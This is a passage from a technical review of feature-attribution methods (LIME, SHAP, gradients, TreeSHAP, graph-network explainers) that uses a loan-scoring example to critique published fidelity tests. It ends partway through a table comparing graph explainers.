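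Their conclusion still holds, but there is a better reason for it. Switching a feature on and off yields only one informative number, sin(wx₀), and many different weights produce the same number. For example, at x₀ = 0.5, weights of π, 5π and −3π all give 1, so the results can't distinguish a wave from one five times as fast. Adding noise to the feature produces outputs at many points, which can distinguish these weights.

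The problem with sine waves also affects any other model whose output rises and then falls. The model f(x) = x(4 − x) returns 0 at both x = 0 and x = 4, so an on/off explainer gives the feature an attribution of 0 at x = 4, even though the slope there is −4.

Han and colleagues use these results to advise on choosing an explainer. For continuous features, they recommend plain gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight explainers suits features that take several separate values, such as the number of children. LIME, for example, would compare three children with none but never with two or four. The advice is sensible for someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes, but someone who wants feature contributions would have to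 ignore the advice on continuous features.

### Experiments on life expectancy and home credit

Han and colleagues tested their claims on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 rows and 20 features, such as health spending and immunisation rates, for 193 countries between 2000 and 2015, and the models use it to predict life expectancy. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features, and the models use it to predict whether the applicant made payments without falling 90 days behind.

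They trained four models on each dataset: a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers of eight units each. The networks were small even by 2022 standards and only slightly outperformed the simple models. On home credit, the logistic regression was 74% accurate and each network was 75% accurate. On life expectancy, the networks' squared error was about a sixth lower than the linear model's. The networks may therefore be close to linear over much of the data, which would make them an easy test for linear surrogates.

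For each model, the team explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases. They first compared each explainer's version in a standard software library with the version in their own framework, and the two gave very similar results. The explainers also formed the same two groups as in the table above: SmoothGrad resembled plain gradients, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input resembled one another.

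The next experiment tested model recovery on the regressions. In the life expectancy regression, SmoothGrad and plain gradients returned the linear model's weights, and the other five methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs, as the theory predicts.

The result was the same on home credit, but a logistic regression needs a different surrogate. It passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, so its slopes aren't constant. At a probability of 0.8, each slope is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 times the weight, and at 0.5 it is 0.25 times the weight. A linear surrogate for the probability can't recover the model, so Han and colleagues used a logistic surrogate, whose class contains the model.

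### A ranking that reverses

The last experiment used perturbation tests. For each explanation, the team altered the lowest-ranked features by setting them to zero or adding normally distributed noise. Explainers scored better when the prediction changed less.

On the life-expectancy network with three hidden layers, the five explainers that return contributions did best when the test replaced features with zero. SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when the test added noise. The results were consistent across both datasets and all the models, and when the team altered the top features instead of the bottom ones.

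Han and colleagues present this reversal as an illustration of their no-free-lunch theorem. But the models included linear regression, for which the theorem doesn't guarantee any failure, and the lender's linear model shows how the reversal can happen without any approximation error. Gradients rank income first, so the test alters debt. SHAP ranks debt first, so the test alters income. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, whose average size is about 0.8, the score changes as follows:

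| Explainer | Feature the test alters | Change when set to zero | Average change with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Debt | 10 | 1.6 |
| SHAP | Income | 6 | 2.4 |

Lower scores are better on this test. SHAP does better when the test replaces inputs with zeros, and plain gradients do better when it adds noise, although both explanations are exact. An explainer has an advantage when its neighbourhood contains the same kind of change as the test's.

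The result also depends on the scale of the noise. If debts vary three times as much as incomes, a tester might reasonably add three times as much noise to debt. The average change from altering debt then rises from 1.6 to 4.8, and SHAP's ranking scores better under noise as well.

The meaning of "zero" is another hidden choice. Han and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so setting a country's health spending to zero gives it the lowest level in the data. Replacing features with their averages instead could produce a different ranking.

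### Additive models

On/off explainers can be exact for a much larger set of models than the linear ones. Write an additive model as h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) and so on, with one curve h for each feature. Switching feature i from off to on changes its term from hᵢ(0) to hᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves the other terms alone. The output is therefore

a constant + the sum of zᵢ × (hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(0))

This is linear in the z's even when the h's are nonlinear. LIME with on/off switches, SHAP and occlusion all return exactly hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(0). Integrated gradients does too, because it multiplies the average slope of hᵢ between 0 and xᵢ by xᵢ, which gives the total change in hᵢ.

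The debt term in the original loan model, −debt², shows this. For a debt of 2, these four explainers all correctly gave −4, but gradient times input gave −8 because it applied the slope at 2 all the way down to zero. An additive model is therefore simple enough for an on/off explainer, but an explainer that uses the slope at one point needs a linear model.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests feature-additive explainers on models that are sums of known effects, so the correct contributions follow from the formula. An effect may involve several features, as in x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, so many of these models aren't strictly additive.

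They tested five explainers: LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, SHAPR and PDP. MAPLE, like LIME, fits a local linear model. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. PDP, short for partial dependence plot, shows the model's average output as one feature varies.

The explainers don't all report contributions, so Carmichael and Scheirer had to convert some of the outputs. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average case. If the lender's average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 4, SHAP gives our applicant 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 for income and −2 × (5 − 4) = −2 for debt. Adding the average contributions of 12 and −8 gives the earlier 6 and −10. The study's version of LIME fits coefficients to standardised feature values instead of on/off switches, so Carmichael and Scheirer rescaled the coefficients and multiplied them by the inputs.

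They also needed a fair way to score interactions. When two features have a joint effect, there is no correct way to split it between them, so they add up the explainer's attributions for both features and compare the sum with the joint effect. In the original loan model, income and years jointly contribute 12. SHAP's attributions of 6 and 6 add up to 12 and count as correct, while occlusion's 12 and 12 add up to 24 and count as an error.

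On 2,000 artificial models, every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best overall. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, so its average covered mainly the easier ones and made it appear to improve with more features.

The second part of the study used real data, with neural networks and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the correct ones. A distance of 0 means the two sets of contributions are proportional, 1 means they point in unrelated directions and 2 means they point in opposite directions.

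| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO home credit, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO home credit, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
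| Handwritten digits, image network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Carmichael and Scheirer answer their title question with a nuanced "no", but the table's results for SHAP on tabular data are closer to a yes. Theory also predicts a yes, because SHAP's attributions for a group of features always add up to the group's contribution minus its average, even if the features interact. SHAP's errors on the artificial models therefore probably come from the software, which estimates the attributions from a sample of feature combinations.

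The poor results for LIME and MAPLE come partly from converting their slopes into contributions. Multiplying a local slope by the input gives the correct contribution only if the curve is a straight line through zero. Otherwise, it makes the same mistake as gradient times input does with debt. That may be why both explainers did worse on the curved GAMs than on the networks. Their slopes could still have been accurate for the effect of small changes.

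SHAPR's errors surprised the two authors, but correlation between features is a plausible cause. When features are correlated, SHAPR can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because its value carries information about one the model does use. This credit counts as an error because the correct contributions come from the model's formula.

The study also checked whether the explainers that best predicted the model's output gave the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 1.0 for the COMPAS network down to 0.2 for the home-credit GAM, so a surrogate can evidently predict the output well and still get the contributions wrong.

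### Additive and tree surrogates for a logistic model

The explainers so far describe one prediction at a time. A global surrogate approximates the model on the whole dataset, so its fidelity reveals mismatches between the model and the surrogate class that an explainer fitted to a small neighbourhood could miss. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, fitted two kinds of global surrogate, GAMs and small decision trees, to logistic regressions on four datasets. They mainly studied whether fidelity differs between groups of people, but they also report overall fidelity.

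They measured fidelity with AUROC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random case that the model labels positive above a random case that the model labels negative. Guessing scores 50%.

| Prediction | Input columns | Fidelity of GAM | Fidelity of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 7 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Passing the bar exam | 14 | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Income above $50,000 | 33 | 100.0% | 96.1% |
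| Death in intensive care | 49 | 99.5% | 84.6% |

A GAM whose output passes through the right S-shaped curve includes logistic regression as a special case, so it can recover the model almost perfectly. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can only approximate a sloping boundary such as 3x₁ = 2x₂ with a staircase, and each step uses up a split. A small tree also has too few splits to cover a weighted sum of dozens of features, which is consistent with the decline down the last column. Four datasets are too few to prove that the number of features is the cause, though, and the intensive-care model was also unusual in labelling only 4% of cases positive.

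AUROC is a forgiving measure. A surrogate that halved every probability would still score 100%, because the ranking would stay the same.

The team repeated the comparison with neural networks that had one hidden layer. The GAM's fidelity fell on every dataset, to between 90.6% and 99.3%, but was still higher than the tree's each time. These small networks are apparently still closer to additive models than to small trees.

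LIME's results mostly followed the same pattern, with higher fidelity on the logistic regressions than on the networks. On the intensive-care data, however, fidelity was lower on the logistic regression (84.2%) than on the network (92.6%). This may be partly because positive labels were rare, which makes AUROC unstable.

SHAP scored 100.0% on every model in the runs with balanced training data, including the networks. However, Balagopalan and colleagues tested local explanations only at the explained input itself, where SHAP's attributions always add up to the model's output, so the score doesn't measure whether the surrogate is accurate for any other input.

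### When the true explanation loses

When a model's weights are readable, comparing explanations with them seems the obvious test. Dai and colleagues counted how many of an explanation's top five features were also in the top five by weight, then compared these scores across groups of people. On German Credit, SHAP and integrated gradients had significantly different scores for men and women (p = 0.008 for each), while plain gradients and SmoothGrad showed no difference at all between groups on any dataset.

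This may reflect the test more than the explainers. A logistic regression's slopes are in the same order as its weights for every applicant, so gradients should get a perfect score for everyone. SHAP's contributions also depend on each applicant's feature values, so their order can correctly differ from that of the weights. If men and women have different typical values, SHAP's scores on the test can differ between them too. Carmichael and Scheirer reject using raw coefficients as the correct answer for LIME and SHAP, and they seem right.

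A study of hospital notes shows the opposite case, where the model's own explanation gets a mediocre score. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict from admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. They included a logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine, which is more flexible. People can read the effects of both models directly, so the team could compare LIME and SHAP with each model's true effects.

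They scored all three on 100 documents using infidelity. This measure adds random noise to an input and predicts the change in output by multiplying each feature's noise by its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes, so lower is better.

| Explanation | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.001838 | 0.003325 |
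| LIME | 0.001947 | 0.003482 |
| The model's true effects | 0.001918 | 0.003591 |

The true explanation ranked between SHAP and LIME for the logistic regression and last for the boosting machine. Naylor and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and suggest looking for better ways to apply infidelity to text.

The lender's linear model offers a likely explanation. With noise of standard deviation 1, the infidelity of a list of attributions is the sum of the squared differences between the attributions and the model's weights, so lower is better. The weights themselves, 3 and −2, score 0. The true contributions, 6 and −10, score 3² + 8² = 73. Giving both features 0 would score 3² + 2² = 13, much better than the correct contributions. If the true effects in the hospital study were contributions, as seems likely, the noise test was the wrong test for them.

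The scores also fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. In the one document that Naylor and colleagues show in detail, SHAP's top features matched the logistic regression's almost exactly, while LIME's shared only two with them. Yet LIME's average infidelity was only 6% higher than SHAP's. On a separate stability measure, the true explanation scored worse than SHAP and LIME for both models, so an explainer could have scored better by being less accurate.

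Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, and their argument applies well to all these linear cases. Converting weights into contributions, or contributions into weights, removes the disagreements. After that conversion, every explainer in this section's first table predicts the lender's linear model perfectly.

Gradient times input's −8 for debt showed that a slope alone doesn't determine a contribution in a curved model. Calculating the contribution also requires knowing the shape of the curve in between, so the choice of explainer matters for these models.

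## Decision trees and tree ensembles

The loan models so far had slopes that an explainer could measure. A decision tree has no useful slopes. It is a set of yes/no tests on the features, and each route through the tests ends at a leaf with a fixed number on it. Suppose the lender switches to this small tree, with income again in tens of thousands of dollars:

- income of 3 or less: score 0
- income above 3, but two years or less in the job: score 0
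- income above 3 and more than two years in the job: score 10

The applicant with an income of 4 and three years in the job scores 10. So does anyone else with more than two years in the job, whether they earn $31,000 or $300,000. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) writes a tree as a sum of constants, one per leaf, where each constant applies only within a rectangular block of inputs. The output is therefore a step function, flat inside each block with jumps at the edges.

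People usually combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random resample of the data, then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, each to predict the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. If the trees so far give 7 for a case whose true value is 10, the next tree trains on the missing 3. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular gradient boosting libraries. The combined model is still a step function, like a single tree, but with more and smaller steps.

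A linear model is easier to read than a tree ensemble, but it can also mislead people if it fits the data badly. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found that boosted trees were more accurate than linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. They also simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, logistic regression gave more and more weight to irrelevant features.

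### Gradients and linear surrogates on a step

The slope for every feature is zero inside a block and undefined at its edges. Plain gradients therefore return 0 for both income and years, SmoothGrad averages zeros, and gradient times input multiplies zeros by the feature values. Integrated gradients also returns 0 for both, although the score rises from 0 to 10 between the all-zeros reference and the applicant. Its attributions normally add up to that difference, but not when the model's output jumps.

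The zeros are correct for small changes. Another $1,000 of income would not change this applicant's score, so a flat surrogate has perfect fidelity near her. But a surrogate for an applicant who scores 0 would be just as flat, and neither surrogate shows what the score depends on.

Widening the neighbourhood doesn't help a gradient explainer. A horizontal line has the same slope as the tree everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient-matching loss is zero even on a neighbourhood where the two differ by 10 points. This loss therefore fails Han and colleagues' validity condition on trees.

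A surrogate fitted to the outputs does respond to the jump, but its slope depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If the years stay at three and income varies evenly within a distance r of 4, a straight line fitted by least squares has a slope of zero for r up to 1, because the threshold is 1 away. For larger r, the slope is 7.5 × (r² − 1)/r³.

| Distance r | Slope for income | Average squared error |
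|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

Each slope is the best one for its neighbourhood. But a slope of 2.8 suggests that an extra $10,000 adds 2.8 points, and this tree never changes anyone's score by that amount.

Halving the width of the neighbourhood cuts the largest error to a quarter for a smooth model like the parabola, but it doesn't shrink a jump. The tree returns 0 just below the threshold and 10 just above it, so every straight line is off by at least about 5 points on one side. For someone with an income of 3.01, this error occurs within $200 of her actual income.

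### TreeSHAP on a small tree

Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which uses a tree's tests and leaves directly. Like other versions of SHAP, it needs a score for cases in which only some features are known.

Suppose the lender trained the tree on ten past applicants:

| | More than two years in job | Two years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Income 3 or less | 1 | 4 |

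The default rule in TreeSHAP is path-dependent. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, the algorithm follows the applicant's own branch at every test on a known feature, and averages the branches at every test on an unknown one. The weights are the shares of training cases that went down each branch. If the tree tests income first, the rule gives four scores:

- With nothing known, half the cases go to the high-income branch and four-fifths of those have more than two years, so the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.
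- With only income known, it is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- With only years known, half the cases go to the high-income branch, where the applicant's three years lead to 10, so it is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- With both known, it is 10.

Income adds 4 points if it comes first (from 4 to 8) and 5 if it comes second (from 5 to 10), so its attribution is the average, 4.5. Years add 1 point if they come first and 2 if they come second, so their attribution is 1.5. Together, the two attributions account for the 6 points between the average score of 4 and the applicant's score of 10.

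An older method, which Lundberg and colleagues call Saabas after its inventor, credits features only in the order the tree tests them. Here it would give income 4 and years 2. If the two features were independent and each test split the cases in half, it would give 2.5 to the feature tested first and 5 to the one tested second, even though the prediction depends equally on both. Averaging over both orders removes this bias.

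Working through every combination of features takes time proportional to M × 2^M for each leaf, where M is the number of features. For 20 features, M × 2^M is about 21 million. TreeSHAP instead goes down the tree once and tracks what share of the combinations of each size would reach each leaf. Its time per leaf grows with the square of the tree's depth, which is 36 for a depth of six. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so TreeSHAP can handle an ensemble one tree at a time.

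The alternative is to sample combinations, which is slower and adds random error. Lundberg and colleagues estimated the processor time this would take for a model of kidney disease with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. Reducing the random error to 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect would have taken almost two days, and doing the same for interactions between pairs of features more than three years.

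### Scores are easier to explain than votes

TreeSHAP is fast because the ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs. If the lender approves a loan only when most of its trees vote yes, the final output is not a sum. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that computing exact SHAP values for such a vote is #P-hard, even if every tree is tiny. This means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

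Exact explanations are easier to compute for ensembles with fewer trees. For a fixed number of trees, the computation takes polynomial time, but that time grows roughly like the number of leaves per tree raised to the number of trees. Ten trees with eight leaves each give about a billion combinations of leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones if exact explanations are a priority.

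The result is different for other base models. Exact SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a single linear model when a cut-off turns its score into a yes or no. Finding the smallest set of features whose change would flip the decision is easy for one linear model but hard for a vote between two. Neural networks are already hard to explain individually, and combining them doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class, because several networks can be merged into one.

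These are worst-case results, and they assume independent features. They don't contradict TreeSHAP, since Bassan and colleagues note that their Shapley results for classification may not carry over to regression. An explainer can compute exact SHAP values for a forest's average score even when computing them for its majority vote is intractable.

### Two treatments of absent features

If the lender's tree tested years first and income second, it would return the same score for every applicant, but path-dependent TreeSHAP would swap the attributions.

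| Version of TreeSHAP | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income tested first | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, years tested first | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Interventional, either tree | 3 | 3 |

The last row comes from interventional TreeSHAP, a second rule that Lundberg and colleagues also offer. It combines the applicant's known features with the remaining features of each person in a background sample. Half of the ten past applicants had more than two years in the job, so with only income known, the score is 5. With only years known, it is also 5, so each feature gets the average of 1 and 5.

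The path-dependent rule goes wrong because it accounts for the correlation in only one direction. When the tree tests income first, the rule averages years over high earners (four in five of whom had more than two years) but averages income over everybody. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the features used for splitting are independent of the others.

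Ten million applicants in the same proportions would still give 4.5 and 1.5. Liu and colleagues prove that path-dependent values need not approach the interventional ones, however large the sample is. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues built two trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different features first for a sizeable share of cases. The two rules always agree on a tree with a single test, so Sarpong and Commey slightly overstate the problem when they write that the rules disagree whenever features are correlated.

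Because path-dependent TreeSHAP can explain two identical functions differently, it falls outside local function approximation, as DeepLIFT does.

The interventional rule seems better for explaining why a model gave an output, because its answer depends only on what the model computes. However, its running time grows with the size of the background sample (Lundberg and colleagues used 200 cases). It also relies on the model's output for unusual people, such as high earners who have just started their jobs. Someone who wants to learn about real applicants rather than the model may reasonably object to that.

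### Exact values and remaining error

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, without sampling error, but its attributions can still be a poor surrogate. In the interventional case, the surrogate starts at 4 and adds 3 for each known feature, so it predicts 7 when only income is known, while the actual score is 5. As in the original loan model, the error comes from the interaction between income and years. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* proves that SHAP can even be uninformative on trees.

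Adding an interaction term to the surrogate solves the problem here. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values give each feature a separate effect of 1 and the pair a joint effect of 4. The surrogate then correctly predicts 4 with neither feature known, 5 with one known, and 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 with both known.

The depth of the trees limits how many features can interact. A tree with at most three tests on any path can't have an interaction among more than three features. An ensemble of trees with one test each is an additive model, so SHAP describes it without approximation error. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting all the separate and joint effects, and their algorithm, FastPD, computes them efficiently for moderately deep trees. With many features, though, the complete list may be too long to read.

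Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP did best overall across 21 tests of explanation quality. They designed the tests themselves, and many of the tests hide features in ways similar to SHAP's, so the result depends, as usual, on the choice of tests.

### An audit with a flat line

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network. The models classify malnutrition in Madagascar into four levels using 83 features, such as rainfall and rice production. The dataset has only 253 records, three of them at the mildest level.

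For each explanation, the team replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and computed

fidelity = 1 − |original output − new output| / |original output|

They did this for the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features. The table leaves out the results for five.

| Model and explainer | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
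| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

The formula gives a lower score when the top features matter more to the model, although the paper says that a score near 1 means they matter. If removing them cuts the output from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 0.33, and if the output barely changes, the score is nearly 1. A good explanation should therefore get a low score.

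This reverses one of the paper's conclusions. The paper takes LIME's fidelity of 0.984 on the neural network as evidence that LIME's top three features are important. But according to the formula, removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. The paper then averages fidelity with a stability score to get a "Trust Score", which is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP on this network. If fidelity is corrected so that larger output changes score higher, SHAP has the higher Trust Score, about 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

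Ralinirina and colleagues attribute XGBoost's flat line to overconfidence. They think the model's outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that removing any features shifts them by about the same amount, so the test no longer separates good explanations from bad ones.

SHAP and LIME end up with nearly the same score on every model because the explainer's ranking hardly matters once 82 of the 83 features are gone. For XGBoost, removing three features had as much effect as removing 82. A more favourable reading of this result is that the model relies on very few features for each record and both explainers found them. This is plausible for boosted trees trained on 208 records that are easy to separate.

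The study doesn't report the effect of removing three random features, which would help to decide between these readings. If the score stayed near 0.620, the ranking would be irrelevant, and if it rose towards 1, the explainers' top three would be the ones that matter. The score is also an average, so 0.620 could mean that every output changed by 38%, or that 38% of the outputs collapsed and the rest stayed the same.

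TreeSHAP gave some XGBoost predictions attributions of zero for every feature. SHAP values add up to the difference between an output and the average output, so they can't all be zero for a confident prediction far from the average. This counts against Ralinirina and colleagues' suggestion that no feature matters when a prediction is already certain. They may have explained an output that hardly varies, such as the probability of the level with three records.

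The paper passed peer review for a 2026 conference and was presented there, but a late notice about revisions kept it out of the proceedings. The small dataset and contradictory definition make the paper weak evidence about which explainer suits which model.

### Correlated features and retraining

Interventional TreeSHAP gives the same explanation for two trees that compute the same function. But retraining usually produces a different function, and correlated features make this more of a problem. Among the ten past applicants, high income and long employment mostly went together, so a training algorithm could rely mainly on either one.

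Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining could produce.
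- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

One theorem assumes that for any two correlated features, training can produce one model that ranks the first higher and another that ranks the second higher. Under this assumption, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one model puts income above years and another puts years above income. A complete ranking has to choose an order, and a stable one has to use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both is unfaithful to one of them.

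This proof is sound, and the three authors also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But the conclusion nearly restates the assumption, so the important question is when the assumption holds. The authors show that it holds if the features are interchangeable in the data and swapping them in a model gives another allowed model. They also claim that it holds for practically any random training method and any positive correlation, but this relies on a step they call informal. Correlation alone isn't enough. For example, if repayment depends only on debt, and debt is weakly correlated with income, every good model will rank debt first.

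The paper also claims that the imbalance between correlated features differs by model type. For gradient boosting, it says the feature that the first tree splits on gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. Its reasoning is that later trees train on what earlier trees left unexplained, and the first feature has already explained the part that the two share, leaving a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variation.

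The algebra behind the ratio is correct, and Lean confirms it. However, it starts from assumed formulas for how often the trees split on each feature, and it assumes that attributions are proportional to those counts. The authors' own XGBoost experiments show how far the split counts are from the formula:

| Tests per route (maximum) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
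| 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

They correct the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), with α fitted at about 0.60 for trees with a single test. The corrected ratio can't exceed 2.5, which contradicts the claim that the imbalance grows without limit. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, but the experiments used a rate of 1, which applies each tree's correction in full.

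Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Caraker and colleagues briefly argue that it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the others, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. Lasso can do this when features are nearly identical, but with a light penalty it will often keep two weakly correlated features if both are useful.

For random forests, they give what they call an informal argument. The trees train separately, so each of two interchangeable features should get about half the splits, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. With 100 trees and one split each, a typical result might be 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, it might be 5,050 to 4,950, or 1.02. The order can still flip when the forest is retrained, but the misreported difference between the two features is much smaller.

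The paper's three authors are independent researchers, and its title page names no journal or conference. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them, which suggests that the problem is common even if the formulas are unreliable.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions and report ties between features that can't be separated. In simulations, this reduced the rate at which pairs of correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. The average is useful to someone who wants to know which features tend to matter for this kind of data, but it may not explain the score of the lender's applicant, which came from only one of the models.

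## Graph networks and image classifiers

The studies of linear models and trees each used their own tests, so their fidelity scores can't be compared. To test more directly whether explainers work equally well on all models, researchers can run the same explainers on several architectures and score them all the same way. An architecture is the layout of a network before training sets its weights. Researchers have made such comparisons mainly for graph networks and image classifiers.

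### How a graph network works

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node. Each layer updates every node's list by combining it with the lists of the nodes joined to it by an edge, then applying trained weights to the result. After two layers, a node's list depends on everything up to two edges away. The network then classifies single nodes, or combines all the lists to classify the whole graph. An explanation is usually a subset of the nodes or edges, or an importance score between 0 and 1 for each of them.

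Suppose the lender's customers are nodes, with an edge from each guarantor to the person whose loan they back. The network counts an applicant's guarantors who have missed payments and returns a risk of s/(1 + s), where s is that count. An applicant with three guarantors, two of whom have missed payments, has a risk of 2/3.

**GNNExplainer** gives each edge a random weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the message along that edge by that weight. It then adjusts the weights until the weakened graph gives nearly the same prediction as the full one, while a penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The search must also favour small subgraphs, because keeping every edge would trivially reproduce the prediction. In the example, it can drop the guarantor with the clean record without lowering the risk. Dropping one of the others lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.5, so the result depends on how strongly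 the search favours small subgraphs.

GNNExplainer assumes that a small part of the graph is enough to produce the prediction. This fails for an applicant whose three guarantors have all paid on time. Her risk is 0 with or without the edges, so the smallest sufficient subgraph is empty, even though her guarantors' clean records are the reason for her low risk.

**Grad-CAM** applies gradient times input to the node lists from the last graph layer rather than to the input, adds up the results for each node, and sets negative totals to zero. Because it uses gradients, it assumes that the rest of the network is roughly linear. For example, the slope of s/(1 + s) at s = 2 is 1/9, so this kind of calculation gives each late-paying guarantor 0.11, although the two together account for the whole 0.67.

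### Twelve explainers on eight graph networks

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested twelve explainers on eight architectures in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. Most of the architectures differ in how a node combines messages from its neighbours. GCN takes a weighted average, GraphSAGE averages the neighbours and weights the node itself separately, and GIN and GraphConv add the messages. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and ChebNet uses nodes several edges away in one layer. Set2Set and MinCutPool use GCN's layers but combine the nodes differently when they classify a whole graph.

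The team made or adapted six artificial datasets, each with a planted pattern that determines the label:

- **Grid:** does a random graph have a 3 × 3 grid attached?
- **Grid-House:** does it have both a grid and a five-node "house", or only one of them?
- **Stars:** how many star shapes does it contain?
- **House-Color:** is the single-coloured house blue or green?
- **Shapes:** which part of a house, if any, does a node belong to?
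- **Infection:** how many edges separate a node from the nearest infected one?

They used two measures, plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility is how well an explanation's weights separate the planted pattern from the rest of the graph, where 0.5 is chance level. Fidelity is measured by perturbing the input. For whole graphs, an explanation scores well if the network makes the same prediction from the explanation alone and loses that prediction when the explanation is removed. For single nodes, they tested only whether the network makes the same prediction from the explanation alone.

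The table gives the fidelity of five explainers on graphs that contain a grid. A dash marks a missing score. Some scores are missing because the team discarded explanations whose weights were almost all the same.

| Explainer | GCN | GIN | ChebNet | Set2Set | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-Explainer | 0.770 | 0.796 | 0.430 | 0.126 | 0.816 |
| SubgraphX | 0.593 | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.890 |
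| PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.129 | 0.812 | 0.480 | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.584 | 0.262 | – | 0.053 | 0.531 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.580 | 0.066 | – |

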